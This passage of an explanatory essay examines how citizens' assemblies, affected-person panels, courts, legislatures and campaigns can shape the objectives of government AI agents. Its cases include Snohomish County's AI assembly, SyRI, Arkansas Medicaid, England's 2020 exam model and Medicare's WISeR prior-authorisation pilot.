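Lafont does think assemblies can be useful, because people who disagree with a policy can cite an assembly's conclusions to demand that officials justify it. Nobody has to defer to the assembly, because everyone can read its reasons and judge them. Carol's tenants' group could tell the ministry that 100 residents heard the office's case for a week and still found its weights indefensible. When people use an assembly to contest a decision in this way, the quality of its written reasons matters more than the size of its majority.

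### From the lottery to the report

The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020) reviewed nearly 300 deliberative processes of this kind. Citizens' assemblies averaged about 90 members and 19 days of meetings, spread over most of a year. Citizens' juries averaged about 34 members and four days. Most of the "assemblies" on AI have been juries by these standards.

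Organisers usually run the lottery in two stages. For an assembly in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, they invited 5,000 randomly chosen residents aged 16 and over. Of these, 376 (7.5 per cent) applied, and the organisers filled 78 seats so that the group matched the population in age, gender, origin, education and size of home town, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot* (2026).

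This second stage is a stratified lottery, in which each category has a quota. Suppose 250 of the 376 volunteers had degrees, but the quota for graduates was 26 of the 78 seats. Each graduate would have about a 10 per cent chance of a seat, and each of the other 126 volunteers about a 41 per cent chance. When there are several quotas, organisers can use software to find groups that meet them all. One such method, published by Flanigan and colleagues in *Nature* in 2021, gives the volunteers who are least likely to be selected as high a chance as the quotas allow.

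Quotas correct only for the traits organisers measure. People who will give up several weekends to discuss government probably differ from those who throw the invitation away, even at the same age and level of education. The Snohomish assembly paid each member $500 and provided childcare. Its organisers posted 15,000 letters and delivered about 250 by hand to social service organisations and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address.

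**Learning and witnesses.** The Snohomish members questioned law and technology professors, AI company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway, but nobody who worked for the county. The county executive kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). Several members thought this was a mistake. It would be a serious one for an assembly on an agent's objective, because professors could explain what an error weight is, but only the office's staff could tell members which weights the office uses and why.

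During deliberation, facilitators split assembly members into small groups and try to keep confident members from dominating. In Snohomish, members also acted out scenes, including one in which a caller having a heart attack tries to get help from an obtuse AI operator. They pinned draft recommendations to the walls, and others added comments on sticky notes.

**Voting and report.** Members voted anonymously by phone, and a recommendation needed 80 per cent support to pass. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposals. A proposal that the county should use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace a whole department or type of job, failed with 79 per cent. If all 29 members voted, it was one vote short, and six people blocked it. Such a high threshold makes it hard for officials to dismiss the recommendations that pass, but it also lets a small minority block a proposal. The report still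 listed proposals with more than 50 per cent as having "broad support".

### What assemblies have recommended on AI

In one of the first experiments, in 2019, researchers in Manchester and Britain's data protection regulator convened two citizens' juries of 18 people, each of which met for five days. The jurors considered how far an AI system should explain its decisions if explaining them made it less accurate. Van der Veer and colleagues reported the results in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021). Jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but they thought explanations were at least as important for screening job applicants and deciding which offenders could go into rehabilitation.

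The jurors applied different principles to different cases, and an office could not have predicted their answers from a general survey about trust in AI. Stopping Carol's rent money seems closer to the criminal justice case than to the stroke case, because she would want to dispute the decision.

Belgium held a broader panel in 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. Sixty randomly selected citizens discussed the future of AI in the EU and produced nine key messages, according to FPS Foreign Affairs' *Citizen's panel on AI issues*. One was that AI should help workers without replacing them. The citizens also worried about AI's environmental effects and about deepfakes, which they thought EU policy did not cover well enough, as Press Club Brussels (2024) reported. Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, an account by one of the organisers,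 describes the result as a vision of what is desirable rather than a list of recommendations. It therefore gave officials little guidance on what to change right away.

In French-speaking Switzerland, organisers drew 7,000 addresses at random and surveyed 734 residents. They chose 40 interested respondents for an assembly that met over two weekends in November 2025. The members made 20 proposals centred on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*.

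The Norwegian Board of Technology's *Citizen workshop* was more concrete, giving 26 randomly selected people three invented services to discuss: a digital companion for pregnant women, an AI psychologist, and a system for predicting which young people need help. Participants were positive about AI overall but advised public bodies to begin where the consequences are small and to be cautious with predictive analytics, which is roughly what Carol's agent does when it scores her.

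North Rhine-Westphalia's assembly met on eight days between April and June 2026. The state parliament asked it how digital progress and AI could help people live self-determined lives into old age, including those who are ill or need care. The members recommended a chatbot as the main contact point for questions about care and for submitting applications. They wanted local contacts, such as neighbourhood nurses, to be available alongside it. They also supported the widespread use of robots in nursing homes to relieve staff.

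The Snohomish members, by contrast, mostly wanted limits. They recommended that humans always make final decisions, that staff disclose when AI has helped write an email, and that residents have legal recourse if their data leaks. They also proposed an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees, which would classify each system by risk and plan how to audit it. The board could continue after the assembly ended and examine systems that nobody had foreseen in May.

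The different questions explain at least some of this contrast. If people are asked how AI can support old age, they will think of ways it can, and may never discuss whether an agent should assess applications for care. Even in Snohomish, where some members wanted no AI at all, the county was already using a tool that suggests questions for emergency operators to ask callers. "Why are we here if they're already using this", one member asked, with an expletive. Another, Hillary Moralez, had hoped to stop everything but came to see that as "completely not an option".

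An assembly's remit is the question it must answer. Jessica Rhodes, a Snohomish member who wanted to discuss the environmental effects of data centres, complained that facilitators kept steering her group back to the remit. She and a few others wrote their own recommendations, which the facilitators agreed to attach as an appendix. This is still better than what happens to a rejected statement in Polis, because the members knew what was being left out and could argue about it in person.

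The debate most relevant to an agent's objective was about how high an error rate to allow. One Snohomish group proposed that the county stop using any AI system with an error rate above 15 per cent. Others wanted a limit closer to 5 per cent. It is unclear whether the final 35 recommendations included either limit.

Both tests could be nearly useless in Carol's case. Suppose her office's agent checks 50,000 claims a quarter. It suspends 1,000 people, 300 of them wrongly, and misses 700 people with undeclared earnings. Those 1,000 errors amount to 2 per cent of its checks, so it easily passes both, even though 30 per cent of the people whose money it stopped had done nothing wrong.

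The members might well have seen this if someone had shown them the figures. Al Hleileh, a technology executive who spoke to them, said they wanted to know whether a system could be wrong "specifically, not just wrong in the aggregate". An assembly on Carol's agent should therefore see each type of error separately and set a limit for each. None of these assemblies considered a particular government agent's instructions or error weights, so nobody yet knows how well ordinary people would do this.

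Campaigners now want to make such assemblies routine. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies, Field Reid and colleagues, 2026) proposes a permanent way for the public to take part in international decisions about AI. The white paper was published on 6 July, as the United Nations opened its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The plan combines global deliberation with local "community assemblies" and a "docking point" to connect the two, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026). In its *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), Connected by Data, one of the organisations behind the plan, had already asked the UN to invite assemblies around the world to report to the 2027 Dialogue.

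By September, the campaign was holding workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies, according to Connected by Data's *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance* (2026). A UN dialogue is far removed from decisions like one benefit office's threshold of 70, but a tenants' group could use such a toolkit without waiting for the UN. A report described in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a standing assembly on AI for Britain, which could revisit a subject after an agent has changed.

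### Two people in a hundred

One weakness of choosing citizens by lot is that a government AI agent often makes decisions about a small part of the population, and a small random sample may include almost none of those people.

Suppose 2 per cent of residents claim the benefit that Carol receives. In an assembly of *n* people, the expected number of claimants is 0.02 × *n*, and the chance that there are none is 0.98 to the power *n*. For assemblies of the sizes above, this gives:

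| Members | Expected claimants | Chance of none | Chance of at most one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 (Snohomish) | 0.6 | 56% | 89% |
| 60 (Belgium) | 1.2 | 30% | 66% |
| 78 (North Rhine-Westphalia) | 1.6 | 21% | 54% |
| 100 | 2 | 13% | 40% |
| 500 | 10 | under 0.01% | under 0.1% |

These figures assume that claimants are as likely as anyone else to accept the invitation. If they are half as likely, an assembly of 100 would have only one claimant on average. People who work shifts or look after children might well accept less often.

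The people who most need a hearing are rarer still. If the agent suspends one claimant in ten and 30 per cent of those suspensions are wrong, then 0.06 per cent of residents have wrongly lost their money. On average, it would take about 17 assemblies of 100 people to include one of them.

Quotas for age, gender and education don't solve this. Organisers could add a quota for claimants, but a proportional quota would guarantee only the two seats. British Columbia had a similar problem in 2004, when its lottery for an assembly on electoral reform filled 158 seats without selecting any Indigenous people, and the organisers added two Indigenous members.

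Having few claimants as members matters even if the other members are fair-minded and hear claimants as witnesses, because a witness leaves after her session and most of the work happens later, in small groups. If someone then says that honest people have nothing to fear from a check on their wages, a carer in the group can describe what happened to her in March. If an assembly with two claimants splits into ten groups, at least eight groups will have no claimant to do this. This weakens Landemore's argument from diversity, and it is hard to see how the result could meet Habermas's test, which refers to the people a rule affects.

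### Extra seats, separate panels and trained representatives

The simplest remedy is oversampling, or giving a group more seats than its share of the population. An assembly of 100 could reserve 20 seats for claimants chosen by lot from the office's records, perhaps with ten of those seats for people whose payments the agent has stopped. Every group of ten could then include two claimants.

The extra seats cause a problem when the assembly votes. If every vote counts equally, claimants have ten times the influence their share of the population would give them, and the office can call the result rigged. If organisers weight the votes to match the population, the 20 claimants together count for two votes out of 100, as they would have without the extra seats. They would have influenced the discussion but could still easily lose the vote.

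A reasonable compromise is to count everyone equally but publish the claimants' votes separately. If 75 per cent of the other members support a threshold and 90 per cent of claimants oppose it, the ministry should have to explain why it sides with the people who bear none of the risk. Organisers could instead require a majority in both groups, which works like Polis's cross-group score. That would protect claimants well but also let them block any check they disliked, including reasonable ones.

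A panel made up only of affected people would go further. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for personal data. A randomly selected "consent assembly" would decide on behalf of the people whose data an organisation wants to use, and could set conditions. A panel with the same power over an agent would reach the fourth layer, because it could refuse to let the office use the agent at all. The proposal is a thought experiment, meant mainly to replace the consent notices that people click through online.

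Fifty claimants would know far more than a general assembly about late wages, confusing letters and what happens when the rent is due. They might also speak more freely if they didn't have to justify claiming benefits to strangers. But overpayments also affect the other residents who pay for them, and the office's reply that overpayments leave less money for other claimants deserves an answer. An office that wanted to ignore a panel made up only of claimants could also dismiss it as an interest group.

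The two bodies would work better in sequence. A panel of claimants could meet first, decide which of the agent's errors do the most harm, and choose some of the witnesses. A general assembly with extra seats for claimants could then set the weights, and would have to reply in writing to any of the panel's findings that it rejected. This would cost more and take longer, so it makes sense only for agents that can do serious harm.

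Claimants also face risks that other members don't. They depend on the office they are criticising and may worry about angering it. If the office counted a $500 fee like the one in Snohomish as earnings, the agent might flag Carol for taking part. The office would have to exempt the fee and keep the members' names from its caseworkers.

The third remedy selects people for their experience rather than by lottery. In *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Anna Lenhart proposes that the US government recruit and train people who have been subject to AI decisions, and involve them in buying and regulating the systems. Her model is a programme at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines. During the AIDS epidemic, patients demanded a say in how companies tested drugs. The FDA says it now appoints patients and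 carers to its advisory committees, typically as special government employees, and that they can see confidential information.

Lenhart suggests two pilots. In one, the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, would include representatives when it buys AI systems that make important decisions about people. In the other, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would include them when it develops standards. Congress could also write a flexible version of the programme into future AI laws.

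Lenhart argues in part that the people who live with an agent's decisions should help choose which definition of fairness it follows, because a system can't satisfy all the mathematical definitions at once. Suppose undeclared earnings are more common among claimants with several employers than among those with one. An imperfect agent generally can't give both groups the same rate of wrongful suspensions, the same rate of missed overpayments, and the same share of suspensions that turn out to be correct.

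The comparison with medicine is a good one because patient representatives help choose a trial's endpoints, the results that count as success. A company might measure whether a tumour shrinks, while patients care more about whether they can get out of bed. Similarly, an office might measure money recovered, while Carol cares whether innocent people keep their homes. A representative involved in procurement could raise this before the office buys the agent, and could see error weights that the office refuses to publish in a register.

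But the agency would choose the representatives, so it could pick agreeable ones, and two or three people can't speak for every kind of claimant. The programme could select them by lot from volunteers, or let claimants' organisations nominate them. A federal pilot would also not directly help people who depend on state agencies, like the woman who challenged Idaho's Medicaid software.

Lenhart acknowledges the danger of "participation washing", in which an agency invites people in for show and gives them no influence over the decision. Giving representatives access to confidential information may make this harder to expose. A representative who learned the office's error weights could object to them in the meeting, but she might not be allowed to tell Carol's tenants' group about them.

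## The view that only outside power moves the state: courts, legislatures and campaigns

Polis, citizens' assemblies and trained representatives all depend on an authority that is willing to listen. Some campaigners, lawyers and political theorists doubt that a public body will give up an objective it likes just because people ask. They would advise Carol Hayes's tenants' group to sue the benefit office, lobby the legislators who fund it, or get her story into the newspapers until the minister decides that the threshold of 70 is not worth keeping.

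### Pettit, Mouffe and participation-washing

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her life at will, even if they never do. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master can change his mind. By this standard, Carol isn't free just because the benefit office usually pays her on time.

Every government has to interfere with people, for example by taxing them. Pettit thinks people must be able to contest its decisions effectively, or its power is arbitrary. He doesn't think consent is enough, since nobody consents to every decision. The authority has to decide on grounds that others can examine, people need a channel for objecting, and a suitable body has to hear and settle each objection. Carol's appeal gives her a channel, but if the officials who decide it answer to the head of debt recovery,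 she still depends on their goodwill.

In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit later added the test that people who lose out from a decision should be able to put it down to bad luck, not to ill will towards people like them. Carol could hardly put it down to bad luck after learning how little weight the office gives to wrongly stopping her rent money.

But Pettit thinks tribunals and ombudsmen, rather than campaigners, should handle complaints that would go badly in a political fight. Complaints from benefit claimants could be among these, because claimants are often unpopular with voters.

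In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), the political theorist Chantal Mouffe rejects Habermas's hope that free and equal discussion could lead to a rule everyone accepts. She argues that every consensus excludes somebody and reflects who had power when people reached it. Calling that consensus reasonable also makes anyone who still objects look unreasonable. She wants democracies to turn enemies into adversaries, who accept each other's right to compete but don't pretend to agree.

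The head of debt recovery and the tenants' group want different things, and a shared statement that the office should be fair would hide this. Mouffe's theory is less helpful for setting the threshold. Someone has to choose a number, and the losing side has to live with it until the next dispute.

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues made the more practical complaint that "participation-washing", the danger Lenhart acknowledges, can legitimise choices an organisation has already made. They distinguished participation as work, such as labelling data, from participation as consultation and participation as justice, which requires lasting relationships and a shift in power.

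Carol's office could buy an agent, hold a workshop about the wording of its letters, and then tell journalists that claimants had helped to design it. The tenants' group would then be worse off than if it had stayed away. Taiwan's government, however, did adopt rules similar to the proposals that came out of the Uber discussion. A fair test of an invitation is whether the participants could have changed something the authority wanted to keep.

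### How institutions resist

Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, examined what happens when people contest AI without being invited to. They searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest" and "lawsuit", which returned 296 results, and added cases from news reports and two earlier studies. Removing duplicates left 87 candidates. They kept cases in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable organisation, and stopped adding cases when new ones added nothing new. The final set had 43 cases, involving both companies and governments.

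The challengers were affected individuals, public-interest groups, workers and their professional bodies, and regulators. Individuals mostly complained or sued after something had gone wrong. Public-interest groups coordinated cases, approached regulators and ran media campaigns, often over harms too spread out for one person to prove. Workers sometimes objected before any harm had occurred. Regulators counted as challengers when gaps in the law left them unable to give orders.

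The organisations usually resisted, and Pi and colleagues sorted their tactics into six types:

- They denied responsibility. The software company Workday argued that employers, not its screening tool, made the hiring decisions.
- They denied or played down the harm. New York's police said they had no institutional relationship with the facial recognition company Clearview AI, which investigative reporters later contradicted.
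- They tried to close off the challenge. São Paulo argued that its metro's facial recognition system was exempt from Brazil's data protection law.
- They defended the algorithm, sometimes by blaming staff. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to accuse a pregnant woman, the police chief blamed "poor investigative work".
- They kept information secret. Idaho claimed that the formula behind its Medicaid budgets was a trade secret.
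- They made small concessions or delayed. Some fixed the complaints of the people who sued and left the system alone.

Carol's office could use any of these. It could restore her rent money the day her lawyer files a claim, which would help Carol but leave her colleague suspended.

Outcomes ranged from compensation for one person to new laws, and many disputes ended with little change or no resolution. Challengers did best when the harm was obvious, someone was clearly responsible, and the organisation had an easy alternative. Four disputes with all three features ended within a year. Challengers did worse, even with publicity, when the harm was still in the future and their demands threatened something the organisation cared about deeply. São Paulo defended its cameras as a public safety measure and argued that abandoning them would cost more than keeping them.

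The Idaho dispute, which the disabled woman at the 2024 workshop described, has lasted fourteen years. When the state refused to reveal its formula, the claimants argued that it had denied them a meaningful chance to contest the cuts. They won a court-ordered replacement in 2017, but the state had not fully introduced it when the study came out. Pi and colleagues conclude that what matters most early in a dispute is evidence of harm, and after a win, the power to enforce a promise.

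The study can't show how often contestation succeeds, because it covers only cases that attracted enough attention for someone to document them. Many failed complaints and many quiet corrections leave no public trace.

### Three systems that governments withdrew

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication (SyRI) combined data on work, benefits, taxes, housing and debts to flag people who might be committing fraud. Municipalities used it in poorer neighbourhoods. The government kept the risk model secret and didn't tell people when the system had flagged them. A coalition of civil rights groups, a trade union and two well-known writers sued.

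In February 2020, the district court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but they could not check whether the system was a proportionate way to pursue it. The government did not appeal, and it stopped using SyRI. The case therefore changed the fourth layer, the use of the system, but left the objective intact. In 2024, parliament passed a law that campaigners had nicknamed "Super SyRI", which lets certain partnerships of agencies share data.

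In 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm instead of nurses' judgement to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would get through Medicaid. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, the journalist Colin Lecher reported in *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018). Nearly half of recipients had substantial cuts, according to Pi and colleagues. Officials pointed out that some people had gained hours, and called the algorithm "much more objective" than human assessors.

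Legal Aid of Arkansas sued for several recipients. The state argued that they first had to go through its appeals process, but the Arkansas Supreme Court disagreed. In May 2018, a judge struck down the algorithm for everyone in the programme because the state had adopted it without giving the public proper notice and a chance to comment. The court treated the software as a rule that had to go through rulemaking procedures, which is close to what Citron had recommended ten years earlier. But the judge did not decide how much care anyone should get, and in 2019 the state brought in a different assessment tool.

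After Britain cancelled exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, England's exam regulator used a model to adjust teachers' predicted grades. The education secretary had told the regulator to keep the spread of grades similar to earlier years. The model relied heavily on each school's past results, so it could mark down an excellent student at a school that had rarely produced one.

On 13 August, students found that the model had lowered almost 40 per cent of A-level grades in England. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, called the results "robust" and "dependable". Students protested outside the education ministry, some prepared legal challenges, and many Conservative politicians heard from furious parents. Four days later the government abandoned the model and gave students their teachers' grades where these were higher.

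This is the only one of the three cases in which the government gave up the model's whole purpose, which was to keep grades in line with earlier years. It did so knowing that the share of top grades would jump, and it had a simple alternative because the teachers' grades were already on file. But exams resumed, and by 2023 the regulator had brought grades back close to their pre-pandemic level.

### Medicare pays for savings

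In January 2026, the US government began a six-year test of AI in Medicare, its health insurance programme for older and disabled people. The test, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, is running in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

WISeR introduces prior authorisation, in which a doctor asks the insurer to approve a treatment before giving it. Private insurers routinely require this, but traditional Medicare rarely has. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) calls WISeR one of the largest expansions of the practice in the programme's history. WISeR applies to treatments such as steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal.

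The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, hired one technology company for each state. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) allows the companies' software to approve a request without human review, but a clinician must review every refusal. Little is public about the software, so it is unclear how much of each review it does.

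Medicare has a problem with waste. The application document cites an estimate that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on services of little value in 2022. It also cites an earlier test of prior authorisation for regular ambulance trips, which found no harm to the quality of patients' care or their access to it.

But the pilot may target the wrong part of the problem. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026), an analysis by a health policy research organisation, found that skin substitutes accounted for 83 per cent of 2024 spending on the services the pilot covers, mostly because their price had risen sharply. Prior authorisation doesn't lower prices, and CMS separately set a standard price for skin substitutes that it expected to cut spending on them by almost 90 per cent. Most patients who face the new reviews will be seeking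 other services. About 207,500 people in the six states received at least one of the listed services in 2024, and nationally 86 per cent of such patients had treatment for orthopaedic pain.

### Why the payment formula is the objective

Medicare's ordinary contractors receive money to cover the cost of reviewing claims. The WISeR companies earn a share of the spending they avert. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes the payment for each refused request in four steps, which amount to:

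payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × payment rate × quality multiplier

The benchmark is roughly what Medicare pays on average in that region for a visit that includes the treatment. The discount allows for savings the ordinary contractors would have made anyway. The payment rate is the company's share, and the quality multiplier reflects how accurate and prompt its decisions are.

Suppose the benchmark is $2,000, the discount 3 per cent, the payment rate 10 per cent and the multiplier 1. A refusal is then worth 2,000 × 0.97 × 0.10 × 1 = $194. Depending on its decision and what happens afterwards, the company would earn the following:

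| Company's decision | Does the treatment meet Medicare's rules? | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Approves | Yes | $0 |
| Approves | No | $0 |
| Refuses | No | $194 |
| Refuses, and nobody gets the refusal reversed | Yes | $194 |
| Refuses, and a resubmission or appeal succeeds | Yes | $0 |

The company earns as much for wrongly refusing a treatment as for correctly refusing one, unless someone gets the decision reversed. It earns nothing for an approval that spares a patient months of pain.

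CMS argues that the quality multiplier and other safeguards discourage bad refusals. But internal documents obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, show that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 per cent. With a 10 per cent cut, each refusal in the example would still bring in $174.60. A company with the lowest score would earn slightly more from 112 refusals than the $19,400 a company with a perfect score would earn from 100.

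Some of the other safeguards are stronger. A clinician has to spend time on each refusal but may not have to on an approval. The company is paid only once for each patient and treatment, however often the doctor resubmits the request, and it has to pay for the repeat reviews. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or end the contract. Nobody has shown that a company tried to earn more by refusing care it knew Medicare should cover.

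CMS could fairly say that the companies' objective is to apply Medicare's existing coverage rules, which the pilot does not change. But those rules leave room for judgement, for example about whether a patient has tried enough other treatments first. The formula rewards a company for favouring refusal in doubtful cases, and challenging one patient's refusal does not change the formula. If CMS instead paid a flat fee for each review and fined the company equally for wrong approvals and wrong refusals, the company would have a different objective, even with the same software and coverage rules.

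### An appeal after the bill

Suppose a doctor wants to give a retired teacher in Ohio a steroid injection for severe back pain, and the company reviewing his request refuses it. He can resubmit the request as often as he likes and ask to discuss it with another clinician. But neither he nor his patient can file a formal appeal yet, because Medicare allows appeals only against denied claims, and there is no claim until the doctor has given the injection and billed for it.

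Before giving the injection, the doctor must warn the patient in writing that Medicare probably won't pay. If she goes ahead and loses the appeal, she may have to pay for it herself. If she can't take that risk, she gets neither the injection nor an appeal, and the company keeps its payment unless a resubmission succeeds. The doctor could skip prior authorisation, but the company would then review the claim before Medicare paid it. CMS says that patients keep all their appeal rights, but those rights help only patients who can afford to be treated first.

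### The first nine months

In Texas, the company approved about 62 per cent of requests at first and 84 per cent after a physician's review, according to Washington Post figures cited in Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). Private Medicare plans often approve more than 90 per cent, but they cover a different mix of treatments, so the rates are only roughly comparable.

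*Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors complained about delays and paperwork in Medicare's trial of AI prior authorization, and that some called the trial "horrendous". EFF sued CMS in March 2026 to obtain the companies' contracts, any tests of their software, and any audits. On 8 September, EFF published about 1,000 pages of records, which *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes.

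Companies were supposed to answer within 72 hours, but one request had waited 83 days. Two companies had together refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and one of them, Virtix in Washington state, had refused more than it approved. Ohio's company, Innovaccer, had warned CMS a month before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that the company would have to approve every request automatically until it was. A planning document from June 2025 listed services that CMS might add later, including cancer treatment and air ambulances. All this comes from EFF, which opposes the way the pilot works, but the figures are from CMS's own files.

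A second release in October contained CMS's letters to four of the companies. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that New Jersey's company had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter in February, a backlog it took responsibility for. Arizona's company had sent no decision letters, which it blamed on technical problems and a rushed start. CMS also questioned Virtix about its pattern of refusals and threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments. Hanson points out that the letters show regulators doing their job and don't establish that anyone lost care they needed.

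The best evidence on patients so far comes from a study in the medical journal *JAMA*, which the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* summarises. Researchers compared health records from the six states with the rest of the country, for the two years before the launch and the six months after. Use of steroid injections for back pain fell by 15 per cent, and use of the other targeted services by about 20 per cent. Services that CMS had planned to include but left out showed no decline, which suggests that the reviews caused the drop.

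Injections were down about 21 per cent in the first quarter but only 9 per cent in the second, perhaps because doctors learned how to get requests approved. The researchers couldn't tell whether the care patients missed was necessary or wasteful, so CMS could present the drop as a success while its critics present it as a harm.

### From the auditors to the Senate floor

Four Democratic senators found a way to challenge the pilot itself under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires an agency to send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and Congress can cancel the rule through a fast procedure that a Senate minority can't block. CMS had not sent WISeR to Congress, and in December 2025 the senators asked the Government Accountability Office whether CMS should have done so, according to the Senate Finance Committee (2026).

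GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision issued on 12 May, found that the notice announcing the WISeR pilot was a rule because it could change who got paid. The decision rejected the health department's arguments that the pilot was exempt because the notice was only guidance, participation was voluntary, and coverage stayed the same. Participation was voluntary for the companies, but doctors in the six states had to either ask for approval beforehand or face a review afterwards. The ordinary contractors still formally paid or denied each claim, but they had to follow the companies' decisions. CMS had therefore given real decision-making power to companies that used new technology and earned money from averted spending.

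GAO treated the way CMS paid the companies as one reason the pilot mattered to patients and doctors. Congress could then vote on a contract term that an office might call an internal detail. GAO did not find that the formula had caused bad refusals, and it noted that the pilot's effects were still unclear.

A week later, two House Democrats introduced *H.J. Res. 187* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) to cancel the rule, and Senator Ron Wyden led a matching resolution in the Senate. On 9 June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee voted to end the pilot through a spending bill, as Olsen (2026) reported in *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*. The same committee had tried this in 2025, but Congress dropped the measure from the final law.

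On 16 July, the Senate defeated Wyden's attempt 46 to 50 along party lines, according to Olsen (2026) in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*. The House spending bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running.

Hanson notes that the law expires on 11 December 2026, so the next spending bill offers opponents another chance. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January. Even then, a resolution to cancel the pilot would need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

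By early December, outsiders had obtained documents that CMS had not volunteered, and the pilot had come closer to repeal than most technical programmes do. CMS had also postponed two of the treatments, including deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, to allow more time to prepare. The version history in CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) shows that the agency amended the payment terms in December 2025, before the launch, but the companies still earn a share of the savings. The campaign has led senators to argue about that incentive in public but has not changed it.

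### Making the council vote first

Members of Congress objected to WISeR within weeks of its announcement, but CMS had already designed the pilot. Some American cities and counties require earlier debate, at least for surveillance. Santa Clara County in California passed the first such law in 2016, and the American Civil Liberties Union has since promoted a model version, which Seattle, Oakland, San Francisco and others have adapted.

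Under a typical ordinance, the police or another department must publish a report on a technology's purpose, cost and likely effects, along with a policy for its use. The public can comment at a hearing. The department can't buy or use the technology until the elected council approves it, and must then report on its use every year. This process reaches the fourth layer before the department has a system to defend, and councillors can also change the rules in the policy.

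Refusals appear to be rare, although reliable counts are hard to find. San Diego passed its ordinance in 2022, after residents learned that police were using cameras in streetlights that the city had presented as a way to save energy and study traffic. The following year, police asked for 500 streetlight cameras with licence plate readers. The city's privacy advisory board voted against them, but the council approved them. In 2024, the council loosened the ordinance.

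The clearest refusals have covered whole technologies. San Francisco's 2019 surveillance ordinance banned city departments from using facial recognition, and several other cities followed. In 2022, a similar California law on military equipment required the city's supervisors to vote publicly on whether police could use robots to kill in extreme cases. The supervisors voted to allow it, and reversed themselves a week later only after a protest campaign.

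A low refusal rate doesn't prove that such laws are useless. A department may drop a weak proposal before anyone votes, or accept tighter limits to win approval, and neither would be counted as a refusal.

A similar law for government AI agents could require Carol's office to get the council's approval before using an agent to suspend payments. The councillors should see the error weights, the recovery target and any contract that pays by results, since they would learn very little from a description such as "an AI tool to support caseworkers". They could also require the office to seek approval again before changing any of these. Existing surveillance ordinances probably wouldn't cover most of this. Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft, who studied Seattle's law in *Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability* (2019), thought its procedures offered useful lessons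 for algorithms, but its drafters had not designed it for algorithms.

### Who can afford to fight

Lawsuits are expensive. EFF had to sue just to learn how WISeR's companies were performing, and the disabled claimants in Idaho needed lawyers for more than a decade. In Britain, a tenants' group that sued and lost might also have to pay some of the government's legal costs.

A lawsuit can take less work than individual appeals when one case can help everyone. Suppose Carol's office wrongly suspends 300 people each quarter, and an adviser spends ten hours on each appeal. The appeals take 3,000 hours a quarter and leave the threshold unchanged. A lawsuit that took 5,000 hours and overturned the rule would save more time than it took within six months. But the group can't know in advance that it will win, and 300 people still need their rent money while it tries.

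Delay is therefore a more serious problem. Britain's exam model lasted four days after results came out, whereas Australia's Robodebt scheme sent people unlawful debt notices for about four years. Courts can sometimes shorten the wait by suspending a system before they reach a final decision. In Arkansas, a judge protected the people who had sued while their case went on. A legislature can also require, in the law that authorises an agent, that payments continue while a serious challenge is pending.

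The bias towards organised groups is harder to fix. The exam model's results upset hundreds of thousands of families on the same morning. WISeR's critics include the American Medical Association and hospital groups, which have lobbyists. They may be right about the patients, but their members earn money from the treatments under review, so CMS has reason to treat their objections with some suspicion. Carol and her colleague have no such allies. Late wages affect a few claimants each month, most of whom have never met, and a minister might gain votes by being tough on them.

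Governments can reduce this bias by funding legal aid and letting organisations bring cases for people who can't, as a human rights group did for Uber's French drivers. Regulators could also investigate without waiting for a complaint. But the legislature that has to give these bodies money and powers is usually the same one that set the savings target.

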